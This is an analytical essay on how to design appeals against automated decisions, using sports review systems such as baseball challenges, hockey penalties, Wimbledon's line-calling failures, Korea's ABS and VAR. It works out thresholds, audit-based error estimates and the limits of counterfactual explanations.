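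In Sox Machine's *Minor league challenge system requires different kind of plate discipline* (2024), a reporter who watched five games under the new limit thought that having one fewer challenge mattered a good deal. A better test would compare the errors left uncorrected in the two leagues, since cameras tracked the pitches in both.

MLB made the cut to reduce interruptions, but challenges take little time. MLB found that each one added 13.8 seconds in 2025 spring training games, so the 4.35 challenges in an average 2026 game would take about a minute. Human review of an insurance claim or an essay takes far longer, so the case for a limit is stronger there.

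Players seldom run out of challenges at a moment when it hurts them. In the first 62 games of 2026, Petriello counted 22 times that a team used up both challenges before extra innings, only four of them in the first five innings. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* simulated tennis sets with three failed challenges allowed and found that a player would be unable to correct a call because he had no challenges left about once in 320 sets. This lowered his chance of winning the set by an average of 12 percentage points, so he lost roughly one set in 2,600 because of the limit. Even with much more frequent challenges, he lost only one in 356 because of it.

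Tennis Abstract concluded from a simulation that three challenges are enough, which seems right for a player who wants to win. In the simulation, a fourth challenge would rarely help someone who had lost three. But it assumed that players would keep challenging at their existing rate, which the limit may already have lowered, so it can't show how many errors players would find if failed challenges had no penalty.

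In theory, unlimited free challenges would find every error, because L is zero, so the threshold is zero and a player should challenge every call that goes against him. Someone would then have to review nearly everything, and it would be simpler to let the reviewer make the original decisions. An unlimited system, such as Wimbledon's for video reviews, therefore relies on something else, such as effort, delay or embarrassment, to limit requests.

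### Hockey's penalty for failed challenges

The National Hockey League (NHL) went further and penalized teams for failed challenges. Coaches can challenge a goal for offside, when an attacker enters the scoring zone ahead of the puck, or for an attacker's interference with the goaltender. At first, a team lost its timeout if its challenge failed. theScore's *Would a delay of game penalty solve the NHL's coach's challenge problem?* reported that one team executive wanted a harsher penalty to discourage coaches from challenging "50-50" calls.

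From the 2017–18 season, a team that failed an offside challenge received a two-minute penalty, during which it played with one fewer skater. A team that failed an interference challenge still lost only its timeout, so those challenges serve as a comparison. The table uses figures from Winging It In Motown's *How successful is your coach with the coach's challenge*. The numbers of successes are calculated from the published rates.

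| Season | Offside challenges | Successful | Interference challenges | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 91 | 33 (36%) | 152 | 34 (22%) |
| 2016–17 | 126 | 41 (32%) | 160 | 44 (28%) |
| 2017–18, offside penalty begins | 71 | 40 (56%) | 188 | 56 (30%) |
| 2018–19, to December 24 | 37 | 23 (62%) | 75 | 19 (25%) |

Offside challenges fell by 44 percent in the first season of the penalty, while interference challenges rose. Coaches lost 54 fewer offside challenges than before and won only one fewer. The penalty seems to have deterred mainly challenges that would have failed, although the number of offside goals that officials missed may also have changed from year to year.

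Coaches can be this selective because their video staff check a replay first. Offside also depends on where the puck and the skater were, so a good replay usually settles it. A batter has no replay, so a similar penalty in baseball would probably deter many more well-founded challenges.

The NHL extended the penalty to all failed challenges in 2019–20. In the first 1,015 games of that season, coaches made 133 challenges, down from 222 the season before, and the success rate rose from 38 to 57 percent. The number of successful challenges fell only from 84 to 77. The comparison is rough, partly because the league had also begun allowing challenges over missed stoppages in play.

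The results for interference, which depends on judgment, are less reassuring. Officials overturned 35 goals in 82 interference reviews in 2021–22, according to *NHL video review discussed on first day of general managers meetings*, an article on the league's website. In 2017–18, before the penalty applied to interference challenges, coaches won 56 of them. Overturned goals were back up to 62 by March of the 2024–25 season, which the league attributed to closer games. The following season, coaches won only 24 of 67 interference challenges before the Olympic break, as The Hockey News reported. A penalty can't make challengers accurate when they struggle to predict what the reviewer will decide. Appeals decided by human judgment may have the same problem, since they resemble interference more than offside.

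The threshold rule suggests that the penalty shouldn't have frightened coaches much. A successful challenge is usually worth a goal. If the opposing team scores during a fifth of penalties, a failed challenge gives up an average of 0.2 goals, and the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or 17 percent. Winging It In Motown cites a similar estimate by the analyst Matt Cane that a trailing team needs only about a 20 percent chance of success on an offside challenge. Penalties did even less harm in the 2020 playoffs. Scouting the Refs' *Coach's Challenges for 2019-20 Stanley Cup Playoffs* (2020) recorded ten penalties for failed challenges, during which opponents scored once and the penalized teams scored twice. With only ten cases, luck probably played a large part.

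By this standard, a "50-50" challenge is an excellent one. By December 2018, Detroit's coach Jeff Blashill had lost 24 more challenges than he had won, the worst balance in the league. But he had also gained 12 goals from interference challenges, more than any other coach, at a time when a team lost only a timeout for a failed challenge, and most teams never used their timeout.

### Fees and who can afford them

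A fee works like hockey's penalty, with L measured in money. Texas, for example, charges $50 for an unsuccessful rescoring request. If a higher score is worth $200 to a family, the family should appeal when the chance of success exceeds 50 / (200 + 50), or 20 percent.

If the state kept the money either way, the family would compare qG with the whole fee, and the threshold would be 50 / 200, or 25 percent. The difference is much larger for small errors. For a correction worth $40, a refundable stake of $50 gives a threshold of 56 percent, so a family with a clear case should still appeal. With a nonrefundable $50 fee, nobody should appeal, even if certain that the score is wrong.

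Refunds don't remove the unequal burden. Suppose losing $50 hurts one family as much as losing $200 would hurt a richer one. If both value the higher score equally, the poorer family's threshold is 50 percent and the richer family's is 20 percent. The richer family would make many appeals that the poorer one would drop, so errors against poorer people would be harder to find in the appeal records.

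Dallas avoided this problem for its students by having the district agree to pay for failed requests. At $50 for each failed request, Texas districts would owe about $2.6 million for spring 2026, or about $190 for every score raised.

Letting everyone lose the same number of challenges for free would treat rich and poor alike, but not necessarily fairly. People face automated decisions at very different rates, whereas two baseball teams face a similar number of calls in a game. Someone who relies on several public benefits would therefore exhaust a yearly allowance sooner than someone who rarely deals with the state. A limit per decision would avoid this. A yearly limit hardly matters to a patient who expects only one denied claim, since they have no later appeal to save a challenge for. A hospital that contests thousands of denials would have to ration its challenges as a baseball team does.

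### Small errors that nobody has reason to appeal

A budget can work well for challengers but still be a poor way to find faults. Suppose an umpire made 1,000 mistakes like the one against Lowe and ten like the one against Marte. The small mistakes would take 32 runs from batters in total, and the large ones about 8. Players following the policy would challenge about eight of the small mistakes and nine or ten of the large ones. In the record of successful challenges, the two problems would look about equally common, although the small mistakes were a hundred times as common and did four times as much damage in total.

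The players would be acting rationally. Each challenger weighs what he would lose if the challenge failed against the value of correcting his own call, and he gains nothing from helping to correct the other 999. Similarly, if software overcharged thousands of customers by a few dollars each, no customer would have much reason to use a scarce appeal on it.

For the organization, an appeal is worth reviewing when q(G + D) exceeds R, where D is the value of finding a fault that affects other cases and R is the cost of the review. Challengers usually ignore D and R, so they make too few appeals about small, widespread faults and too many about isolated errors that matter to them but are expensive to review.

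D applies only to the first few appeals about a fault, since later ones add little once someone has found it, and this makes the problem easier to solve. If each error independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being appealed, the chance of at least one appeal is over 99.9 percent for 1,000 identical errors and about 55 percent for 100. A tight budget therefore does less harm when someone investigates each successful appeal for a wider fault than when the reviewer only corrects the case at hand. A nonrefundable fee larger than the value of a correction is worse than a tight budget in either case, because it removes the incentive to make even one appeal.

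Generous challenge limits also have a drawback, which grows when the reviewer is fallible. The baseball policy produced 0.18 more successful challenges a game than players did, but also 1.37 more failed ones. When ABS is the reviewer, those failures do almost no harm to accuracy. But a human reviewer who granted 90 percent of the extra well-founded appeals and 12 percent of the extra unfounded ones would add about as many errors as they removed.

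For appeals against a machine, this evidence favors limiting failed appeals rather than all appeals, and refunding any stake when an appeal succeeds. It doesn't support copying baseball's two challenges or hockey's penalty, which suit professionals who face many similar calls and, in hockey, can check a replay first. A much smaller penalty could deter someone appealing a single decision with little evidence. An organization could also let people report a suspected error for free without asking for a ruling on their own case, which would help it notice small, repeated errors without adding to the reviewers' caseload.

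## What happens when a machine's judgment cannot be appealed?

A competition can also allow no challenges. Wimbledon ended challenges to line calls in 2025, when cameras took over all of them, and Korea's top baseball league has required umpires to follow a machine's ball and strike rulings since 2024. In both sports the machine makes the first call, as software does when it scores an essay, so their experience applies to other automated decisions more directly than American baseball's does. The best-documented failures came from an operator, a setting and an umpire, not from a camera misjudging the ball.

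### The missed call on Centre Court

From 2007 to 2024, players at Wimbledon could challenge the calls of human line judges. In 2025 the All England Club, which runs the tournament, dropped challenges and replaced the line judges with live electronic line calling, in which Hawk-Eye tracks every shot and a recorded voice announces "out." The system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, according to Reuters' *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests* (2025).

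On July 6, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was serving to Sonay Kartal of Britain in the fourth round. The first set stood at 4–4, and Pavlyuchenkova needed one more point to win the game. Television replays showed that Kartal's backhand landed well beyond the baseline, but no "out" call followed. The speakers played the word "stop" twice, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the match, consulted the review official and ordered the players to replay the point.

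Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replayed point and soon lost the game (Associated Press, 2025). "You took the game away from me," she told Helwerth. She still won the match 7–6, 6–4.

The club first said an operator's error had affected "the point in question," but its review found that the failure had lasted longer. In Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025), a spokesman said operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls in that time. Helwerth made two of them himself, although nobody had told him the tracking was off.

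Those two calls probably helped to hide the fault. Each one decided its point correctly, but the tracking stayed off. Similarly, each successful appeal at Facebook restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The failure became public only when Helwerth didn't make the third call.

### What the umpire could and could not do

Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, confirmed in Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) that Helwerth was free to call the ball out, and said she assumed he felt he hadn't seen it properly. But Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen it land out.

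The two accounts may be compatible, because an umpire can think a ball was out without being sure enough to rule on it. The International Tennis Federation's *Grand Slam Rulebook* (2026), published the following year, allows a chair umpire to overrule a human line judge only if the mistake is clear beyond reasonable doubt. To change "in" to "out," the umpire must have seen a space between the ball and the line and speak up almost immediately. That standard protects a line judge who was watching the line. It makes much less sense when nobody has made a call, but an umpire used to it might still hesitate.

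Helwerth couldn't check a replay because the club had abolished the old review procedure, so viewers at home had better evidence than the official deciding the point. If the 2025 rules matched the 2026 edition, Pavlyuchenkova couldn't take the dispute to the tournament referee either. The 2026 rules let a player ask the umpire to verify a call, but they don't allow appeals to the referee on questions of fact.

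Replaying a point is a reasonable compromise when nobody can tell who won it, but here the correct call was known and would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. The replay made her win the point again, so she alone suffered for the operators' mistake. Kartal thought the replay was the fairest solution. According to Front Office Sports, former Wimbledon champion Pat Cash called it "mind-boggling" that Helwerth hadn't ruled on a ball that landed right in front of him.

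### One fix, then a different failure

The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand. That should prevent the same mistake, but it doesn't address the breakdown in communication that followed. Bolton said both the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have told Helwerth the system was down. The 2026 rulebook makes the review official responsible for monitoring the system and immediately reporting any malfunction to the chair umpire and the referee.

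The system failed again two days after the Centre Court match, for an unrelated reason. In a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, Fritz hit a forehand that landed well inside the baseline, and the recorded voice announced "fault," which applies only to serves. According to the club's explanation in theScore's *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal*, the software hadn't registered the start of the point because Fritz had begun his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court, so it was tracking his forehand as a serve. Umpire Louise Azemar-Engzell stopped play and ordered the point replayed. Khachanov won the replayed point, but Fritz won the match.

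For 2026, Wimbledon introduced video review on six courts, but only for certain judgments by the chair umpire, such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026). Players may also ask for a review of hindrance, when an umpire decides that something put a player off a shot. They can request unlimited reviews, but they still can't challenge an electronic line call. Reuters' examples don't include a ball that the machine fails to call, so it isn't clear that the new rules would have helped Pavlyuchenkova.

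Wimbledon also began showing "out" and "fault" on its scoreboards because spectators had struggled to hear the recorded voice. The US Open added red lights to the net posts in its two main stadiums (Dickson, 2026, *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*). These signals make a call harder to miss. But if a light comes on only when the ball is out, an unlit light can mean that the ball was in or that the system is off. A separate light showing that tracking is active would distinguish the two cases.

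Electronic line calling was never meant to settle some of the disputes of 2026. At Wimbledon, Arthur Fery complained about a missed let, a serve that clips the net and must be played again (Lawson, 2026, *Arthur Fery’s let-call complaint at Wimbledon*). At Indian Wells in March, Jack Draper lost a point because the umpire decided, after a video review, that his gesture had distracted Daniil Medvedev. People can still disagree about whether a gesture distracted an opponent, even when a replay shows it clearly.

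### When finality makes sense

The organizers argue that line calls should stay final because the tracking is accurate. According to the Associated Press, Bolton thought the club had no reason to bring back line judges and only had to keep the tracking switched on.

There is a good argument against allowing appeals of Hawk-Eye's line calls in tennis. Hawk-Eye now makes the original call and would normally give the same answer if it reviewed the same data, so a useful challenge needs a different reviewer. But an umpire watching from a chair is likely to be worse than the cameras at judging a close ball, so hearing appeals could add errors.

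But the argument assumes that the machine is working. Suppose a system makes 10,000 line calls in a tournament and gets ten wrong, an overall error rate of 0.1 percent, with all ten errors in one game when someone had switched it off. As in the earlier example, a fallible reviewer who heard appeals from the whole tournament would raise the number of errors to about 16. If the same reviewer heard appeals only from the game with no tracking, and players appealed all ten missed calls, the number would fall to about one, because the reviewer corrects 90 percent of appealed errors.

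Organizers could keep close calls final and still let players ask whether the system was tracking the ball. An official can answer by checking the system's status, without estimating where the ball landed. If the system was off, the umpire could rule from a replay.

Pavlyuchenkova complained about a system that wasn't running, while Emma Raducanu, who lost to Aryna Sabalenka in the third round, disputed a working system's call that Sabalenka's shot had clipped the line. "That call was for sure out," she said (Malay Mail, 2025). She may have been right, but a player's view of a close ball is weak evidence against a set of cameras, and there was no independent measurement to settle the matter. Khachanov told reporters after his quarter-final that he preferred human line umpires (RNZ, 2025).

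Feng Li, who studies information management at City St George's, University of London, objected that the arrangement left no immediate remedy when something broke. In an article that Armstrong (2025) posted for the university, he noted that the club had kept about 80 former line judges as assistants on court, but they had no say in the calls. Li also warned that mixing human and automated judgment tends to blur responsibilities. That seems to have happened to Helwerth, who had the authority to call the ball but didn't know he needed to use it. Giving umpires a general power to overrule the machine might make the confusion worse. It would be clearer to have umpires make the line calls whenever tracking stops, with an alarm to alert them.

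### A missed strike in Korea

Major League Baseball uses the automated ball-strike system (ABS) only to review challenged pitches. The Korea Baseball Organization uses its version to judge every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The system sends "ball" or "strike" to the home plate umpire's earpiece, and the umpire announces it. Umpires must follow the ruling unless the system fails to read the pitch properly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Highest Level of Disciplinary Action in History*.

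On April 14, 2024, the NC Dinos were leading the Samsung Lions 1–0 in Daegu with two out in the third inning. NC's pitcher, Lee Jae-hak, threw a pitch that the automated ball-strike system (ABS) ruled a strike. Staff in the ABS control room heard the ruling, but the home plate umpire, Moon Seung-hoon, called a ball.

NC's dugout had a tablet that showed the machine's rulings, but it ran on the stadium's Wi-Fi and could lag by 20 seconds to a minute (Bulley, 2024, *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*). Lee had thrown three more pitches by the time his manager, Kang In-kwon, came out to protest. The umpires conferred, and their crew chief, Lee Min-ho, then told the crowd that Moon had heard "ball" in his earpiece. He acknowledged that the ABS monitor showed a strike, but said the call would stand because a team had to object before the next pitch.

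A broadcast microphone had picked up umpire Lee Min-ho telling fellow umpire Moon to say that he heard "ball," adding, "That is the only way for us to get out of this." The KBO later confirmed that the earpiece had relayed "strike."

The rule on objections was of little use to NC because the team had to object before the next pitch, and the evidence could take up to a minute to arrive. The call stood because of that deadline, even though the umpires had publicly admitted it was wrong. Lee's explanation might also have led the league to look for a fault in the audio equipment when the mistake was Moon's. The control room staff had heard the correct ruling, so the league could probably have disproved Lee's story without the broadcast, but only if someone had thought to check.

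The Korea Times (2024) reported that the KBO took all three umpires involved off duty the next day. On April 19 the KBO ended Lee Min-ho's contract and suspended Moon and the third base umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, for three months without pay.

The KBO then changed the procedure so that each dugout would receive the machine's rulings through an earpiece at the same moment as the umpire, according to *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices to track automated calls in real time* (2024), another report in the same newspaper. If the umpire's call differs from the machine's, the team can ask the umpire to confirm the ruling before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the pitch ended the inning. The ABS official at the game can also step in without a request.

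Under this procedure, teams can check only whether the umpire relayed the machine's ruling correctly. The reviewer can answer that by consulting the machine's record, so a wrongful reversal is unlikely. Kang welcomed the change but said it should have come before the trouble.

The KBO has since widened its separate video review system for other plays. From 2026, officials reviewing one play may also correct a clear mistake they notice in another, even if neither team asked about it, according to Starnews (2026).

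An umpire who only relays a ruling may be unable to explain it. Choi Ji-man, a former major leaguer who played in Korea's minor league in 2026, told Gil (2026), in *이건 진짜 아니다, 국제 경쟁력 떨어져*, that he had asked an umpire how a pitch could be a strike. He said many umpires answer that they don't know either.

### Which failures can an onlooker detect?

The incidents in tennis and baseball fall into four types.

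| Failure | Example | What an onlooker can notice | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Kartal's backhand | A missing call, if the ball was clearly out | A status display or system log |
| Wrong setting | Fritz's forehand, tracked as a serve | A call that makes no sense | A record of the setting in use |
| Faulty relay by people | The missed strike in Daegu | A mismatch, given a copy of the machine's ruling | The machine's record |
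| Measurement error near a boundary | Raducanu's disputed call, if she was right | Nothing reliable | A more accurate instrument |

Onlookers caught the two Wimbledon malfunctions because the results were obviously wrong. In live line calling, silence normally means the ball was in, so a system that is off gives the same result as one that has judged the ball good. If Kartal's shot had been out by an inch, play would probably have continued and the outage might have lasted longer. People outside sport can face the same ambiguity. For example, a benefits claimant may be unable to tell whether an application never reached the software or is just delayed.

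A wrong setting can be just as hard to spot. In Major League Baseball, the top of the strike zone depends on the batter's height, so entering a height four inches too tall would raise the top of the zone by about two inches. Every call would still seem plausible. The batter might suspect an error, but he would need to see the height on file to prove it.

Good records and a second copy of the output can therefore expose the first three types of failure without anyone measuring the ball again. They can't reveal small measurement errors, because the record contains the same error as the ruling. Cricket's review system explicitly allows for such errors in close decisions.

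Korean players and clubs have complained for years that the automated strike zone shifts from one stadium to another. The KBO tested this in April 2024 by firing balls from a pitching machine at a memory-foam board with the zone drawn on it, which gave the league a physical mark to compare with the tracking system's ruling. *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests* (Yoo, 2024) reports that the league ran the test at all nine ballparks and concluded that the differences were smaller than some teams had claimed.

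The complaints continued in May 2026, when a club official told Kim (2026), in *'If the players hadn't been pushed this far,' KBO's lack of communication*, that the zone's coordinates could move from day to day in some stadiums. Most clubs compare ABS with broadcast images and with TrackMan, another tracking system, and some also use Hawk-Eye. The official said his club treats TrackMan's coordinates as correct. The 2024 tests can't rule out a shift that developed later, but a disagreement between two trackers doesn't show which is wrong.

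Comparing two trackers over many pitches can at least reveal a steady shift that no batter could establish from one call. Suppose the trackers typically differ by half an inch on a single pitch, at random. Over 100 pitches those differences mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about a twentieth of an inch in the average, so a one-inch sideways shift in one tracker's zone would be clear. The league could then repeat the foam board test to find out which tracker had shifted, provided the shift was still there.

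Appeals would be a poor way to find a shifted strike zone even if the KBO allowed them. The shift turns some balls into strikes on one edge of the plate and some strikes into balls on the other, so each error would look like an ordinary close call. If the reviewer used the same cameras, every appeal would fail, making the system look accurate.

The ITF now formally tests tennis line-calling systems and grades them gold, silver or bronze. Its *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026) provide for continued monitoring after the initial evaluation. PlayReplay earned a silver grade in February 2026 after accuracy tests, match-play trials and reliability audits, according to the ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system given silver-level status* (2026).

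Better instruments can't resolve every complaint about the Korean zone, because some are about the rule itself. The club official told Kim that human umpires had called a zone with rounded corners, whereas ABS enforces a full rectangle, so batters now face strikes in places where they never had to swing before. A perfectly accurate system would still make those calls. The KBO has told players that it plans to lower the top of the zone for 2027. According to Gil's *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS* (2026), Park Hae-min, the new president of the players' association, said the players would discuss the plan early in spring training so that the league could try the adjusted zone in exhibition games.

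## What should set off a review, and what must the challenger be told?

In most of the examples so far, a review began because someone asked for one. An organization can also send cases to a reviewer when the machine is unsure, require a review of every case of a certain kind, or pick cases at random, but no single trigger leads to a review of every error.

| Trigger | Errors it reaches | Errors it misses |
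|---|---|---|
| Request by the person judged | Harmful errors that the person notices and thinks worth contesting | Errors that are hidden, small or in the person's favor |
| Low machine confidence | Errors in borderline or unfamiliar cases | Errors the machine makes with high confidence |
| Rule covering certain cases | Confident errors and favorable ones, if the rule covers them | Errors in any case outside the rule |
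| Random audit | A sample of every kind of error | Most individual errors, and often rare faults |

Suppose an essay-scoring engine estimates each student's chance of deserving a pass, and a human reviewer reads every essay with an estimate between 40 and 60 percent. The engine gets 500 of 10,000 essays wrong, and 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 essays sent to the reviewer. If she corrects 90 percent of the errors she sees, she will fix 270. She never sees the 200 errors in the remaining essays, and they may include the worst ones. For example, if someone uploaded another student's essay under a student's name, the engine could give it an estimate far below 40 percent and fail her without review. An appeal might catch that mistake, because the student would know she had written something better.

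An insurer could instead have a doctor check every claim over $10,000, however confident the software was. If the rule covered approvals as well as denials, it would also catch mistaken payments, which patients have no reason to appeal. But it would miss a fault that affected only small claims, and a hospital that knew the cutoff could split a $12,000 bill in two to avoid the check.

### Football's two review systems

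In football, a review of the same kinds of decision can be set off by a rule or by a request, depending on the system. Under the video assistant referee (VAR) system, officials at screens check every goal and other major incidents, whether or not anyone complains. Football Video Support (FVS) is a cheaper system for competitions with fewer cameras. FIFA's *What is Football Video Support* explains that FVS has no video officials, so a coach who suspects a mistake usually has to ask for a review.

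To request a review under Football Video Support, a coach must immediately twirl a finger and hand a card to the fourth official, an assistant on the touchline. Requests can concern goals, penalties and direct red cards, but not second yellow cards, according to FIFA's *Football Video Support moving forwards and gaining global momentum* (2025). Each team gets two requests and keeps any that succeed. Under FIFA's *Football Video Support Protocol*, teams get a third request in extra time, and a coach can't withdraw a request after handing over the card. The fourth official also checks the footage after every goal without being asked.

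FIFA has reported how often VAR changed decisions at two tournaments. The 2018 figures come from World Soccer Talk's *VAR checked 335 incidents in World Cup group stage* (2018) and *FIFA referee chief 'pleased' with impact of video ref at World Cup* (2018), and the 2019 figures come from FIFA's *Referee media briefing held before final* (2019).

| | 2018 World Cup, group stage | 2019 Under-20 World Cup, before the final |
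|---|---|---|
| Matches | 48 | 51 |
| Incidents checked | 335 | 537 |
| Decisions changed | 14 | 22 |
| Accuracy before VAR | 95% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy with VAR | 99.3% | 99.8% |

At both tournaments, officials made about 24 checks for each decision they changed. This took a lot of staff time but little playing time, because only 17 of the 335 checks in 2018 became formal reviews. Those reviews averaged 80 seconds each, or about 28 seconds a match, not counting any wait for checks that did not lead to one.

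If 5 percent of decisions were wrong at first in 2018 and 0.7 percent were still wrong afterward, VAR corrected about 86 percent of the errors. That would be an excellent detection rate, but FIFA was grading its own officials. The 2019 figures also call for caution, because the initial accuracy of 95.9 percent is what you get by treating the 22 changed decisions as the only mistakes among the 537. If FIFA calculated it this way, it counted any mistake the video officials missed as a correct decision.

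There is much less evidence on FVS. FIFA's 2025 article mentions about 200 matches in Serie C, Italy's third division, but gives no totals for requests, changed decisions or delays. At that year's Under-20 World Cup in Chile, officials used FVS in more than a dozen early matches, and it affected the course of several, according to an Associated Press report in the Lethbridge Herald (2025).

Nicola Ayroldi, who assigns Serie C's referees, has claimed that FVS cut errors by 90 percent in situations where officials could intervene. Tutto C's *Serie C, Ayroldi promuove il FVS* gives no counts to support this figure. If the figure covers only incidents that coaches challenged, it measures how well referees correct themselves at the monitor and leaves out the errors that coaches missed. It therefore can't be compared with VAR's 86 percent.

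Under Football Video Support (FVS), as in baseball, almost every mistake hurts a team that can challenge it. The weakness of FVS is that a coach must notice the incident and decide at once whether to risk a request, whereas a video assistant referee (VAR) can catch a foul that neither coach saw. Video officials could measure this difference by checking matches played under FVS, without intervening, and counting the errors that no coach raised.

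England may offer a chance to do so. Tutto C's *L'Inghilterra abbraccia l'FVS* reports that the EFL Trophy, a cup for lower-division clubs, will use FVS from the round of 16. Cooperativa's *Inglaterra probará el "desafío del director técnico" en el VAR* (2026) says England's trial of coaches' challenges will start in January 2027. However, RTÉ's *VAR variation rejected by Championship clubs* reports that clubs in the Championship, the second division, rejected FVS for the 2026–27 season.

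Neither system reviews everything. Football's rule-makers have proposed letting competitions add clearly mistaken corner kicks to the decisions VAR can review, provided that the check doesn't delay the restart (FIFA's *IFAB Annual Business Meeting supports further measures to improve match flow*). Until a competition adopts that change, a wrongly awarded corner can lead to a goal, and video officials aren't allowed to correct the award of the corner.

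### Estimating the errors nobody appealed

To learn how many errors its appeals miss, an organization has to examine judgments that nobody appealed. Suppose a machine makes 1,000,000 judgments in a year. People appeal 8,000 of them, and reviewers correct 4,000. Auditors then draw 2,000 at random from the 992,000 unappealed judgments and find that 32, or 1.6 percent, are wrong.

If the same share of all the unappealed judgments is wrong, about 16,000 errors remain uncorrected (0.016 × 992,000 = 15,872). The detection rate is then

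4,000 / (4,000 + 15,872) ≈ 20 percent

The auditors could easily have drawn a few more or a few fewer errors by chance. The standard error, which measures how much the error rate would typically vary between samples, is √(0.016 × 0.984 / 2,000), or about 0.28 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent range of 1.05 to 2.15 percent for the error rate. That means between 10,400 and 21,300 uncorrected errors, and a detection rate between about 16 and 28 percent. An audit four times as large that found the same error rate would narrow the range for the detection rate to 18 to 23 percent.

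We can't get this estimate from the appeal records, because they would look the same whether the unappealed judgments contained 1,000 errors or 100,000. The detection rate would be 80 percent with 1,000 errors and under 4 percent with 100,000. Applying the 50 percent overturn rate to the unappealed judgments would give an absurd figure of nearly half a million errors. People choose what to appeal, and in this example they choose well, so an appealed judgment is about 31 times as likely to be wrong as an unappealed one.

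The estimate depends on the auditors being right. If they found every real error but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of correct judgments, about 20 of their 32 findings would be false alarms. The true detection rate would be around 40 percent, twice the original estimate. Having a second person independently check the 32 findings would take little work and would remove many of the false alarms.

Auditors should also record whom each error helped. If half of the 32 errors favored the person judged, appeals would have corrected about a third of the harmful errors and probably none of the favorable ones. The overall figure of 20 percent would not show that difference.

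Random audits are an inefficient way to correct individual mistakes. About 2 percent of all judgments in the example are wrong, so auditors would have to review roughly 200,000 random cases to find the 4,000 errors that appeals found in 8,000. A small audit can also miss a serious but rare fault. If a fault affected one judgment in 10,000, or 100 people in all, a random sample of 2,000 would include none of those people about 82 percent of the time, but an appeal from any one of them could expose the fault.

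### What a challenger needs to know

When a machine rejects someone's application, they may not know that a machine was involved, let alone what information it used. To decide whether to appeal, they need to know the decision, the rule or criterion behind it, the data it relied on, and how and when to object.

Challengers also need to know if the grounds for the decision change, because they can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. The grounds changed for the Facebook user whose appeal over the police cartoon failed under a different rule. The deadline for an appeal should start only when the evidence arrives. In Korea, the NC Dinos missed a deadline that had started before they received the evidence.

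The reviewer needs the right evidence too. Ostiamare's coach complained after a 1–1 draw with Forlì in September 2026 that officials had looked at the wrong footage and failed to check the opposing team's goal properly (Tutto C's *Ostiamare, D'Antoni attacca il FVS*). If he was right, the review system didn't help because the person deciding never saw the relevant images.

For many errors, the simplest disclosure, the data used in the decision, is also the most useful. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank rejects her because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. She could spot the mistake at once if the bank showed her the figure it had used. An explanation of how the model works would help her far less.

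### What "you would have passed if" can show

Many proposals for explaining automated decisions rely on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in someone's data that would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell Aisha that it would have approved her mortgage if she had earned $5,000 more. That is useful if she applies again, but an appeal requires evidence that the bank was wrong to reject her.

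Counterfactuals can provide that evidence when they show that a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. An applicant may need no further grounds to object if a counterfactual shows that he would have been offered an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged. Often a challenger would need more. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose lawsuit challenged employers' use of personality tests. Behm could establish that the test mattered by showing that a better result would have earned him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on how well he could do the job.

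Finding the right counterfactual can also take many attempts. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might not alter the decision, but changing both might. With ten characteristics that an employer must not consider, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to test. An employer that chooses which explanation to give could avoid all of them and tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD, which would be true but useless to him.

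A counterfactual is even weaker evidence of an ordinary prediction error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows why. Suppose a lender rejects someone who earns $40,000 but would approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns $40,100. Treating two such similar people differently seems unreasonable, so one of the decisions is probably wrong. But the mistake could be the approval, in which case the lender should have rejected both.

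Treating similar applicants differently is sometimes correct. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

Freiesleben and colleagues find similar limits in two other popular methods. LIME makes small changes to a person's data and fits a simple formula to the machine's responses, to estimate which way each fact pushes the result. If LIME shows that requesting a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the machine's risk estimate is probably wrong for some similar applications, though perhaps not by enough to make any decision wrong. Anchors looks for a set of facts that almost always leads the machine to the same decision in similar cases. A person may reasonably think those facts don't justify a rejection, but the conflict shows only that the machine errs somewhere among those cases.

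Most models make mistakes somewhere, so this kind of evidence shouldn't overturn a decision by itself, but it may be enough to start a review. Huang and Grote would require only evidence of a serious possibility of error to start one, which seems sensible when the organization holds most of the information needed to prove the case.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define exactly what it means for a decision to be wrong. In lending, let x be the true facts about an applicant that the lender considers, and p(x) the probability that someone with those facts will repay. The lender chooses a threshold τ and should approve the loan when p(x) > τ. In practice it has only the recorded facts, x̃, and the machine's estimate of the probability, p̂. It therefore approves the loan when

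p̂(x̃) > τ

An automated lending decision can be wrong because the record is wrong, the machine's estimate is wrong, or the lender never considered an important fact. Each problem requires different evidence.

A wrong record is the easiest error to deal with. The applicant proves the correct value and asks the lender to rerun the model with it. If the decision changes, the lender can hardly defend the original decision without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people submit a limited number of alternative values themselves to see whether a mistake in their record affected the outcome.

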